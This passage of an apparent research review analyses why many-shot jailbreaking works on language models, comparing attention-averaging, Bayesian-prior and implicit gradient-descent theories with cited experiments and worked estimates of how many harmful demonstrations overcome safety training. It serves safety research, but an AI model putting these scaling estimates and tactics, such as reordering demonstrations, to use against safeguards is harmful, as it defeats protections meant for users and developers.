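Claude 2.0's success rates provide a more direct check, and the toy model's law does not describe them over the range in which the attack went from failing to working. If the gap between the success rate and its limit shrank as 1/n, each doubling of the prompt would add half as many percentage points as the doubling before it. Averaged over the four misuse categories, the success rate rose by 8.5 points between 16 and 32 demonstrations, by 18.2 between 32 and 64, and by 17.4 between 64 and 128. The law holds only for large n, so it might still apply to longer prompts.

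Slower averaging could account for some exponents below 1. In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly attention over n tokens approaches its limit. On real text, the error shrank more slowly than 1/√n, especially where a few high-scoring tokens could dominate the attention. When they had a model classify scientific papers with each token attending to only a random sample of the others, its prediction errors fell with exponents between 0.27 and 0.46. Because the toy model's gap depends on the squared error, these rates would imply exponents of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Those are still well above 0.1, and the experiment sampled text from a document instead of adding demonstrations.

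### Averaging in trained models

Anil and colleagues left testing their mechanism to future work. Later studies of harmless tasks support the idea of averaging, but they give less clear support to the idea that all demonstrations count equally.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a function vector for a whole prompt and one for each demonstration in it. In prompts with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations, a weighted sum of the individual vectors closely matched the whole-prompt vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). Inserting the sum into a model given no demonstrations recovered most of the whole-prompt vector's effect. A small check with 20 demonstrations gave similar results.

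On plain tasks, such as matching countries with capitals, attention was spread almost evenly across the demonstrations, with somewhat more on recent ones. It was much less even when some demonstrations fitted more than one rule. In one set of ten-shot prompts about verb tenses, the three unambiguous demonstrations received 61% of the attention. Many-shot attacks may be closer to the plain case, because every demonstration in them shows compliance. However, Wang and colleagues tested only small word tasks.

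Mildly uneven attention would not change the exponent. The variance of the weighted average is s² times the sum of the squared weights, which still falls as 1/n if every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the latest few demonstrations kept a large share of the attention however long the prompt was, the variance would shrink more slowly or stop shrinking.

Small transformers can also learn this kind of averaging on their own. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes models trained to predict artificial sequences. One circuit they learned pools information without matching tokens by content and turns the result into a task vector.

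*From Compression to Expansion* by Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) provides the best evidence for the 1/n rate. They measured task vectors in trained models on tasks such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. As they added demonstrations, the vectors' variance fell roughly as 1/n, and so did the distance between the vectors' average position and its estimated limit. The toy model predicts both rates. In it, the variance comes from sampling error, and the distance shrinks as attention to the start token fades. But these rates are for internal vectors on very simple tasks, and the layers that turn a vector into an answer may not preserve them.

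### Many heads and a steady start token

Gao and Gao (2026) give the most detailed tracing so far in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on a task of classifying sentences using invented words such as "foo" and "bar" as labels. To find which parts of the models mattered, they switched off heads and swapped internal values between nearly identical prompts.

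About twenty heads in the middle layers write the type of each sentence, such as complaint or compliment, onto the label that follows it. About ninety later heads compare the new sentence with these records and copy the labels of matching demonstrations. Gao and Gao describe these "readers" as induction heads that match by meaning instead of by identical tokens.

In Qwen3-4B, one of the models, switching off twenty readers together reduced the log probability ratio between the right and wrong labels by 0.74. Switching off twenty random heads hardly changed it, and no single reader accounted for more than 0.09. Using one head in the toy model is therefore unrealistic, but it barely affects the derivation, since hₙ could also represent the combined output of many heads. The toy model's equal weighting is a bigger simplification, because the readers give more weight to demonstrations that match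 the question.

The results for the start token fit the toy model poorly. In Qwen3-4B, the most selective readers gave the first position 34% to 36% of their attention whether the prompt held 12 demonstrations or 18. If extra demonstrations simply diluted this share, it would have fallen from 35% at 12 demonstrations to about 26% at 18. Instead, the demonstrations divided a nearly fixed share of attention among themselves.

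Attention to the first position depended on whether any label had appeared twice. When none had, one reader gave that position 91% of its attention. Gao and Gao traced this to an internal signal that lowers the first position's score once a label repeats. So in this task's short prompts, attention leaves the first position because of a switch-like signal, not gradual dilution. The experiment covered only harmless labelling with up to 18 demonstrations, so it does not rule out dilution over hundreds.

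### Summaries that change with the prompt

In the toy model, a demonstration contributes the same vector wherever it appears, but Wang and colleagues found that earlier demonstrations alter how a model represents later ones. They compared the intact model with a version in which they blocked attention between demonstrations. In the intact model, attention shifted further toward unambiguous demonstrations, and the function vectors usually worked better.

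Anil and colleagues observed a related change in the labels that mark who is speaking. They first computed the average difference between the model's internal vectors for the user and assistant labels across 1,000 conversations. In 100 other ordinary conversations, they replaced these labels with unrelated pairs of words, "banana" and "orange" or "bob" and "helen". They measured how closely the vectors for the new words lined up with this difference at layer 27 of 60, and averaged the results over the 100 conversations.

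Over the first few exchanges, each new word's representation moved toward that of the speaker it stood for, while the real labels' representations changed little. When the assistant spoke first, which is unusual in training data, the model initially swapped the two words' representations, then corrected them.

After a few exchanges, the model represents unfamiliar labels much like the real ones, which helps explain why they did not stop the attack. However, the measurement is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether blocking this change would weaken the attack. The finding also conflicts with the toy model's assumption that the summaries are fixed, at least for the first few exchanges, when the vectors being averaged may still be changing.

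### Directions inside models under attack

For harmful prompts, researchers have so far traced directions in a model's internal vectors more than individual attention heads. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the representation of a fixed harmful request in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a two-dimensional map fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. The request lay in the harmful region after one harmful demonstration and in the harmless region after 16, with the positions for two, four and eight in order between them.

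Sampling error alone would shrink the spread of these points but leave their centre in place. The steady drift is therefore evidence that the centre moves, as it did in the task vectors that Jiang and colleagues measured. But a two-dimensional map leaves out most of what a representation contains, and it cannot show that the drift causes the model to comply.

Bigelow and colleagues came closer to a causal test in their many-shot experiments on psychopathy and other traits. They computed a steering vector for each trait, the average difference between the model's internal vectors on two contrasting sets of prompts. Adding this vector while the model ran shifted the whole learning curve, so the model adopted the trait after fewer demonstrations. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers.

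A single direction can thus produce part of the effect of many demonstrations, much as a task vector does. But Bigelow and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from prompts with several demonstrations were weaker than those computed from a single question, even after they made the vectors equal in length. This result is harder to fit with averaging. Jiang and colleagues' averaged task vectors, by contrast, worked better when they came from prompts with more demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues could not explain their result, and they leave open how the model turns a series of demonstrations into movement along such a direction.

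## Demonstrations as evidence in two Bayesian models

The attention model in the previous section describes how a network might combine its demonstrations. Another line of research treats each demonstration as evidence about what kind of text the prompt is, without modeling the network's internals. A hundred compliant answers to harmful requests are much stronger evidence than one that the next answer will also comply. Applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities as evidence arrives, gives a predicted learning curve. Two groups have fitted such curves to many-shot prompts, with different assumptions about how fast the evidence adds up. Those assumptions largely determine how much protection the models predict safety training can give.

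### Inferring a hidden task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) traced in-context learning to pretraining, where models already have to infer what kind of text they are predicting. Most documents keep to one subject and form. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that recognizes a biography can predict the rest of it better. Xie and colleagues call this kind of hidden property a concept. In their example, the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". The examples point to the biography concept, and GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

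On this view, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts the prompt might reflect:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt).

The last factor is the posterior, a concept's weight after the model has processed the prompt, and the prior is its weight beforehand. Each demonstration multiplies a wrong concept's weight, relative to the right one's, by the demonstration's probability under the wrong concept divided by its probability under the right one. If the logarithm of this ratio averages −r, this relative weight falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations n, roughly as e^(−rn).

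The proof is harder than this suggests, because prompts differ from pretraining text. Real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps can mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still converges to the right concept as n grows without limit, if each demonstration contains enough information about the concept to outweigh the error from the jumps. Longer demonstrations meet this condition more easily.

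The researchers then trained small networks on GINC, an artificial dataset whose documents come from five concepts. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. The networks' accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length. Networks trained on only one concept did not benefit from demonstrations. Networks trained on all five also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training data.

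If large models work the same way, demonstrations only select among things a model can already do, which is one of the two possibilities Brown and colleagues left open. Many-shot jailbreaking would then work because the tendency to comply with harmful requests remains after safety training but has a low prior, and the demonstrations raise its posterior.

### A theorem about behaviour that survives training

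Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived a general result from this picture. They write a model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of a harmful component H and a safe component S:

P = ρ·P_H + (1 − ρ)·P_S.

Here ρ is the prior of the harmful component, its share before any prompt. A prompt changes the shares. By Bayes' rule, the odds of H against S become

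[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · [P_H(prompt)/P_S(prompt)],

so any text that is likelier under H than under S shifts weight toward H.

Wolf and colleagues assume that each new sentence drawn from H adds, on average, more than some fixed amount β to the logarithm of these odds. They then prove that there is a prompt of

(1/β)·(log 1/ρ + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model to within ε of the harmful component's guaranteed level of bad behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1. As long as ρ is above zero, a long enough prompt exists. The required length also grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ. Making the harmful component a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences, however rare it was to begin with. Safety training that suppresses a behaviour without removing it therefore gives limited protection, unless the context window is too short for the prompt.

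The mixture assumes very little, since any distribution can be split into a better-behaved and a worse-behaved part. Holding β fixed is a stronger assumption, because it makes the hundredth harmful sentence as informative as the first. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model produces, and its proof takes the prompt from P_H, which nobody can extract from a real model.

As a stand-in for P_H, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained open model, to express the opposite of a trait the original displayed, such as agreeableness. They then prompted the original model with sentences the copy had generated. The fitted values implied that about three sentences would be enough to reverse the original's behaviour, and it did reverse at roughly that length.

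Estimates of log(1/ρ) across the experiments range from 18 to 30, which corresponds to a prior between roughly one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. β was between 5 and 20, so each sentence multiplied the odds by at least 148, and a few sentences could overcome even a prior this low. Claude 2.0 complied with harmful requests only after dozens of demonstrations, which suggests that each demonstration was much weaker evidence than one of these sentences. The fine-tuned copy may also have differed from the original in style, not only in attitude, which would inflate β.

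Before safety training, β was about a fifth as large. This leads Wolf and colleagues to conjecture that reinforcement learning makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each bad sentence counts as stronger evidence.

They also extended the theorem to conversations in which the user and the model take turns. A well-behaved reply is evidence for the safe component, so each refusal increases the amount of text the user needs. The plain version of many-shot jailbreaking avoids this because the attacker writes the assistant's replies too.

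### A learning curve from Bayes' rule

Arora and colleagues used similar reasoning to predict the whole curve. Their law allows any number of tasks, but modeling an attack requires only a harmful task, in which the assistant complies, and a safe task, in which it refuses. Let ρ be the prior probability of the harmful task, and let p_H and p_S be the probabilities of a demonstration's answer under the harmful and safe tasks, respectively.

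Suppose that the demonstrations are independent and equally informative. The probability of n of them is then p_H^n under the harmful task and p_S^n under the safe one, and Bayes' rule gives the harmful task's posterior:

posterior = ρ·p_H^n / [ρ·p_H^n + (1 − ρ)·p_S^n].

The next answer comes from the harmful task with this probability and from the safe task otherwise. Averaging p_H and p_S with these weights gives

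P(harmful answer) = [ρ·p_H^(n+1) + (1 − ρ)·p_S^(n+1)] / [ρ·p_H^n + (1 − ρ)·p_S^n].

Real models process a prompt token by token, and some demonstrations are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply the number of demonstrations, n, by an efficiency coefficient, κ, which they estimate from the data. A κ of 0.1 means ten real demonstrations count as one ideal one.

The law gives sensible probabilities at both extremes. With no demonstrations, where the plain power law fails, the probability is ρ·p_H + (1 − ρ)·p_S. With very many, it approaches p_H. Safety training could therefore change the prior ρ, the ceiling p_H, or how quickly the probability rises, which depends on κ and on the ratio of p_H to p_S.

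As an invented example, suppose the prior is 1 in 10,000 and each demonstration favours the harmful task by 1.5 to 1. (This would be the case if the harmful answer were 1,000 times likelier under the harmful task and κ were 0.059.) The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and grow by half with every demonstration. They become even when 1.5^n = 9,999, at

n = log 9,999 / log 1.5 ≈ 23.

Suppose that further safety training cuts the prior a hundredfold, to one in a million. The posterior then reaches one half after about 34 demonstrations, only 11 more than before.

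| Demonstrations | Posterior with a prior of 1 in 10,000 | Posterior with a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.57% | 0.006% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 0.33% |
| 30 | 95.0% | 16.1% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 91.7% |

Cutting the prior another hundredfold, to one in 100 million, would add 11 more demonstrations. If this law is right, no realistic reduction of the prior will offset the thousands of demonstrations that long context windows can hold.

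### Tests on artificial text

Arora and colleagues trained the small networks mentioned earlier on their own version of GINC, so they knew the true concepts and priors. When predicting a learning curve from its first 5%, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for the plain power law.

That lead disappeared when the researchers used the first 10% of the curve instead, with average errors of 0.044 for the Bayesian law and 0.042 for the power law. The result also depends on how they simplified the formula. With five concepts, the full law has 31 adjustable numbers, because it includes a separate probability for each pairing of a concept with another concept's demonstrations. The winning version sets some of these probabilities equal, which leaves 16 adjustable numbers. A different way of equating them gave an error of 0.060, barely better than the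 power law, and the full law did far worse at 0.182.

The fitted values were at least reasonable. The five concepts were equally common in the training data, and their estimated priors were noisy but roughly equal. The efficiency coefficient rose with the length of the demonstrations, as it should if longer demonstrations carry more information.

The researchers then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the networks to favour one concept, and imitated an attack by using demonstrations to bring back the other four. Ordinary fine-tuning on the favoured concept's text had little effect on the priors at first. Past a certain amount of training, almost all the prior weight moved abruptly to the favoured concept, and larger networks needed more training to reach this point. Preference training, which teaches a network to prefer one text over another, changed more than the priors. It also lowered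 the probabilities within each concept, even the favoured one, and all four formulas fitted worse as it went on.

### Tests on real models

All four formulas fitted about equally well on the seven Gemma and Llama models mentioned earlier. The Bayesian law's average error was 16.3%. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, and this was the only statistically significant difference between the Bayesian law and the other formulas.

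The average errors obscure large differences between datasets, and the evidence for any particular curve is weakest for harmful requests, which matter most for safety. On the three sets of personality questions, the Bayesian law's error for Llama 3.1 405B was between 0.8% and 1.5%. On demonstrations built from HarmBench requests, the closest thing in the study to a real attack, it was 35%. For one of the small Gemma models, the error on these requests was larger than the average probability. The other formulas did about as badly. The researchers also measured only the probability of a stock opening phrase that signals compliance, not of a complete harmful answer.

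They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had only pretraining, with the instruct version, which has also had instruction and safety training. The instruct model had lower fitted priors for harmful behaviour, but its posterior still approached 100% as the prompt grew. Arora and colleagues see this as further evidence that such training changes only the prior, not the model's knowledge of the harmful task.

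Their own estimates do not fully support that reading. The other parameters changed as well:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency κ, psychopathy questions | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Ceiling p_H, psychopathy questions | about 0.6 | about 1.0 |
| Efficiency κ, harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Ceiling p_H, harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 |

On the psychopathy questions, which have yes-or-no answers, the base model never got far above chance, while the instruct model followed the demonstrated trait almost perfectly. On the harmful requests, the instruct model's ceiling was less than half as high as the base model's. The base model's performance also got worse on long prompts, which complicates the comparison. But the instruct model's results alone support the finding that matters most for the attack, which is that the demonstrations overcame a low prior.

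### An exponential where a power law should be

The Bayesian law has a problem with speed. Independent demonstrations make the remaining doubt shrink exponentially, but Anil and colleagues measured a power law.

In the invented example, if the safe task almost never produces the harmful answer, the probability of that answer is roughly the posterior. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the NLL falls from 5.2 at 10 demonstrations to 1.4 at 20, a factor of 3.7, and then to 0.0009 at 40, a factor of about 1,500. On log-log axes, this Bayesian curve bends sharply downward, whereas a power law with no floor would be a straight line because each doubling of the prompt would reduce the NLL by the same factor.

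The Bayesian law fit real models about as well as the power law partly because Arora and colleagues scored the fits on probabilities. A change from 99% to 99.9% hardly affects such a score, although it cuts the NLL tenfold. Their comparison therefore barely tests the end of the curve, where the two laws differ most.

Bigelow and colleagues dealt with the problem by slowing the evidence down. Their belief-dynamics model, most recently revised in March 2026, works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the harmful concept against its alternative. For a prompt with N demonstrations,

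log-odds = b + γ·N^(1 − α).

The first term, b, is the log of the prior odds, a large negative number for a suppressed behaviour. The second term is the accumulated evidence. The parameter γ sets its strength, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly additional demonstrations lose value. At α = 0, every demonstration counts equally, so the evidence grows in proportion to N. The probability of the harmful answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which is an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1 − α).

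The exponent comes from the earlier power-law measurements. If the nth demonstration contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), the first N together contribute roughly a constant times N^(1 − α)/(1 − α). Bayes' rule does not require this discount; Bigelow and colleagues assume it to match those measurements.

The assumption greatly changes the number of demonstrations needed. If the priors are the same as before and the first demonstration still favours the harmful task by 1.5 to 1, but α is 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N. The posterior then reaches one half at (log 9,999 / log 1.5)², or about 520 demonstrations. If the harmful task's prior is cut to one in a million, about 1,160 are needed.

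| Growth of the log-odds | Demonstrations needed, prior 1 in 10,000 | Demonstrations needed, prior 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.405·N | 23 | 34 |
| 0.405·√N | about 520 | about 1,160 |
| log N | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |

At the earlier figure of about 340 tokens each, 1,160 demonstrations would take up about 390,000 tokens and fit in a million-token window, but 10,000 would not fit.

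The last row is included because only logarithmic growth produces a true power law. If the log-odds grow as log N, the odds grow in proportion to N, and the gap to certainty shrinks as 1/N. With square-root growth, the gap shrinks as e^(−0.405√N), which is slower than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than any power law. The belief-dynamics model therefore uses an exponent taken from the power law but does not reproduce the law. Over the prompt lengths that researchers have tested, the two curves can look alike.

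### Why evidence might add up slowly

One possible reason is that demonstrations overlap. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies a similar formula to prompts generated by a hidden structure that the model must infer, and interprets α as diminishing returns from correlated observations. After fifty compliant answers, the fifty-first is almost certain to be compliant as well, so it adds little evidence. This explanation is plausible, and it is testable because a more varied set of demonstrations should give a smaller α.

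The power law could also be a result of averaging over requests. Exponential curves for single requests can average out to a power law, as in the earlier example with gamma-distributed speeds, so each inference could still be Bayesian with independent evidence. Learning curves for single requests could help to separate the two explanations.

The answer also affects Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because they note that if β shrinks as the prompt grows, the required length may no longer depend on the logarithm of 1/ρ. If the nth sentence contributes evidence in proportion to n^(−α), with α below 1, the total still grows without limit, so a long enough prompt will overcome any prior, though it may have to be far longer than if β were constant. If α is above 1, the total is finite, and a low enough prior would keep the safe component dominant at any length. Curves measured over a few hundred demonstrations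 cannot rule this out for behaviours that training has made much rarer than those in the experiments.

### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues also apply their model to activation steering with the steering vectors described in the previous section. They argue that steering changes the prior, while demonstrations supply evidence.

Their argument rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept such as psychopathy as a direction among its internal vectors. Suppose that the model's log-odds for the concept depend linearly on how far its current vector extends in that direction. Adding m times the concept's vector then changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. A change that does not depend on the evidence has the same effect as a different prior. The full model is

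log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1 − α),

and the demonstrations prevail when the log-odds pass zero, at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1 − α)).

In the square-root example, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers N* from about 520 to 320. Steering that subtracts 2 raises it to about 760.

To test the model, the researchers used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. For each, they measured the probability of the matching answer at 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, and 29 steering strengths. They averaged each measurement over 100 random prompts. They then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α, leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and using the fitted model to predict the results for those.

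On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation between predicted and measured crossover points N* was 0.97. The Bayesian model did about as well on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, although the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was lower, at 0.91. It also reached a correlation of 0.98 on Llama 3.1 70B, which took on the personas after only a few demonstrations. Anil and colleagues likewise found that larger models often need fewer demonstrations.

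These are strong results for a formula with four constants, but the test was limited. The researchers held out steering strengths, not prompt lengths, so they did not test how well the model would predict the effect of a much longer prompt from a few short ones. The probabilities also stay near 100% over much of the range, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit them. A high correlation therefore cannot establish that N^(1 − α) is the right form for the evidence.

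The theory's account of steering has clearer limits. The log-odds changed roughly linearly only for moderate values of m. With very strong steering, the models' answers moved toward 50%, even after many demonstrations of the persona. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that their method of computing the vector may have failed for such models, or that these models may represent the concept nonlinearly.

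They also tested a harmless task that didn't involve the persona questions. The model had to label financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels switched around. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more demonstrations than for the personas. This result is hard to explain if demonstrations only select from concepts learned in pretraining, because few documents can have used those switched labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by combining familiar parts, such as a known task and a known way of rearranging its answers.

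### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian at all

The formulas above could fit well even if models do nothing like Bayesian inference. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for a requirement that a Bayesian learner must meet whatever its prior, and chose the martingale property.

Their example is a trial of a headache drug with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported results. A language model fills in the missing results one at a time. Its forecast for the last patient should be the same, on average, whether it forecasts immediately or first generates results for the 49 patients in between. The generated results contain no new information about the drug, so if they shift the average forecast, the model is treating its own guesses as data.

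Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on artificial data. In one experiment, they showed each model 50 flips of a biased coin and had it continue the series many times. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

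A Bayesian learner becomes more certain at a known rate as data accumulate. In a further test, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 became more certain at a slower rate than this. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

That verdict on the theories in this section is too strong. Some of the drift may come from small errors that build up. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues recognise this and therefore concentrate on shorter continuations. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes all the demonstrations, so the model is not misled by examples it generated itself. The tests also used small artificial datasets and models now several generations old.

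The martingale property applies to learners that ignore the order of their data, which is right for patients in a trial but wrong for ordinary text. Xie and colleagues' theory describes a Bayesian learner whose documents have an order, so it does not have to satisfy the property. The objection applies more directly to the formulas of Arora and Bigelow, in which only the number of demonstrations matters.

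The order of demonstrations does matter in practice. When Xie and colleagues rearranged the same four demonstrations in their GINC experiments, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points, and they note that GPT-3 behaves similarly. Bigelow and colleagues average over random prompts, which removes this variation, and they acknowledge that their model fits averages better than raw data. Their formula may therefore predict how a typical prompt of a given length will perform but be quite wrong about a particular one. An attacker can try several orders and keep the one that works best.

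A model that copied patterns from its recent text, without inferring a hidden task, might produce the same curves, because it could also become more likely to comply as compliant examples accumulated. *Belief or Circuitry?* explicitly raises this alternative. A transformer could do such copying through, for example, the induction heads described in the previous section.

Arora and colleagues argue against one rival, Anil and colleagues' one-head attention model, because it predicts a plain power law, while curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. But the version of the one-head model in which attention to the start token fades also predicts a curve that levels off at both ends, so this argument does not rule out that version.

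They are more cautious about their own theory. They say a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how real models behave, but they do not claim to have proved it, because non-Bayesian formulas fit equally well. They add that current models may be unable to do exact Bayesian reasoning over everything in a web-scale training set, but could still behave in an approximately Bayesian way.

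## Demonstrations as training steps in linear-attention theory

While Bayesian theories describe what a model infers from its demonstrations, another group of theories describes how the network processes them. An attention layer can process the examples in a prompt as if it were training a small model on them. If large language models do something similar, a prompt full of harmful demonstrations works like brief harmful fine-tuning, except that the weights don't change and the effect ends with the conversation. The idea comes from research on linear attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax, whose behaviour researchers can work out exactly.

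### One layer and one training step

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. Each step changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

A prompt contains n examples, each with an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y, which is a single number. The inputs and labels are connected by a hidden rule, y = w·x, where w is a list of d weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The task is to predict the label of a new input, x_q.

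Ordinary training would start from w = 0 and reduce the squared error

L(w) = (1/2n)·Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/n)·Σyᵢxᵢ, so one step with learning rate η gives w₁ = (η/n)·Σyᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new input is then

w₁·x_q = (η/n)·Σyᵢ(xᵢ·x_q).

A linear-attention layer can produce the prediction above without computing w₁. It scores each example by the dot product xᵢ·x_q, multiplies the example's label by that score, and adds up the results. The output equals the prediction if the layer's weights supply the factor η/n.

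For instance, suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the new input is 3. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent moves w from 0 to (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and predicts 6. The attention layer gives the two examples scores of 3 and −3. It adds 2 × 3 and −2 × −3 to get 12, then divides by 2, which also gives 6.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a set of weights that makes a linear-attention layer's computation equivalent to a step of gradient descent. Their construction doesn't show that a layer would learn such weights in training. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took up that question in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. They proved that, for a single linear-attention layer trained on random regression problems, the best possible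 weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which can use a different step size in each direction. For several layers, they proved only that the weights at some critical points of the training objective, where the gradient is zero, carry out one step per layer. These weights need not be the best solutions.

The best step size is smaller when there are fewer examples. If the inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the best step size for n examples of d numbers each is n/(n + d + 1), or about 0.66 when n = 40 and d = 20.

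The same assumptions give a learning curve. A layer with a fixed step size c has an average squared error of

d(1 − c)² + c²·d(d + 1)/n.

This is a power law with an exponent of 1 and a floor, the same form that Anil and colleagues' one-head attention model predicts. Both mechanisms average over the demonstrations, which can explain why more demonstrations help, but not why the measured slopes differ so much between tasks.

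### Tests on transformers with softmax

An Alignment Forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objects that the original experiments used small models, usually with one layer, on toy tasks. The objection is fair, and von Oswald and colleagues themselves limit their account of trained transformers to regression problems, although they suggest that induction heads could be a special case of the same process.

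Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, tested the idea on transformers built like GPT-2, with softmax and several layers, which they trained on the regression task with 40 examples of 20 numbers per prompt. They reasoned that if a model performs one step of gradient descent, an attack designed against that step should also work on the model. They calculated how to alter a prompt so that a one-step learner would output a number chosen by the attacker.

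The attack worked almost perfectly on trained linear-attention layers. On the GPT-2-style models, regardless of depth, it made predictions worse but did not produce the attacker's chosen number. Attacks also transferred poorly between these models and ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, and even between large transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. This last result suggests that the same training recipe can produce different learning algorithms.

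This is good evidence against the literal one-step reading, even on the simple task for which theorists devised it. It does not rule out a looser resemblance, because a model could behave much like gradient descent on ordinary prompts and differently on the altered ones, which look nothing like the training data. Anwar and colleagues compared only outputs, and they say their method cannot identify the algorithm the model uses.

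### A clamp that examples undo

The regression task has no equivalent of a refusal. Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024) added one in *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*. They first trained small GPT-2-style models to predict points on random polynomials of degree 11 or less from example points in the prompt. They then fine-tuned a four-layer model for 150,000 steps to "clamp" its predictions at 0.5. If the true value at a point was 0.3, the model should still answer 0.3, but if it was 1.2, the model should answer 0.5. Training penalized errors above the threshold much more heavily. Values above 0.5 represent harmful answers, which the model can produce but has been trained not to give.

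To attack the model, the researchers filled the prompt with unclamped points from a curve and asked for a point whose true value was above 0.5. They measured the error over 1,000 polynomials at each prompt length. The model became more likely to drop the clamp as the prompt grew, much as language models comply more often as the number of harmful demonstrations increases.

Examples could also teach clamping to a model that had never seen a clamped curve, if the prompt contained enough clamped points. But the model could go back to unclamped values in regions with no nearby examples.

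The experiment shows that a network with about a million parameters, no language and no concept of harm can reproduce the basic pattern of many-shot jailbreaking. It provides much less evidence about the mechanism. Wilcoxson and colleagues measured only the model's outputs, and they do not interpret the result as gradient descent. Longer prompts also both show more unclamped values and reveal more of the curve. It takes 12 points to determine a polynomial of degree 11, so part of the change may come from the model estimating the curve more accurately.

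The Bayesian account also fits only loosely. A clamped curve never exceeds 0.5, so an ideal Bayesian learner would rule out the clamp after one example above 0.5. A trained network may treat that example as noise, or it may need several to overcome its fine-tuning. Plotting the model's answers against the number of examples above 0.5, with the total number fixed, would help distinguish these possibilities.

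### The attack as implicit fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues applied the gradient-descent reading directly to many-shot jailbreaking in May 2026. Their evidence from inside the network is the drift, described earlier, in a harmful request's representation, which they plotted at the prompt's final token. They argue that the drift follows the direction in which actual fine-tuning on the same demonstrations would push the model.

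One part of the argument concerns the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector after attention has gathered information from other tokens. Suppose context changes the input of such a layer from A to A + ΔA. The output changes from WA to W(A + ΔA), where W is the layer's weight matrix. Leaving the input at A and replacing W with

W + (WΔA)Aᵀ/‖A‖²

would give exactly the same output. Context can therefore be described as a temporary change to the weights. But this identity holds for any text at all, including text that teaches the model nothing. It does not show that the temporary change resembles the one that training on the demonstrations would make.

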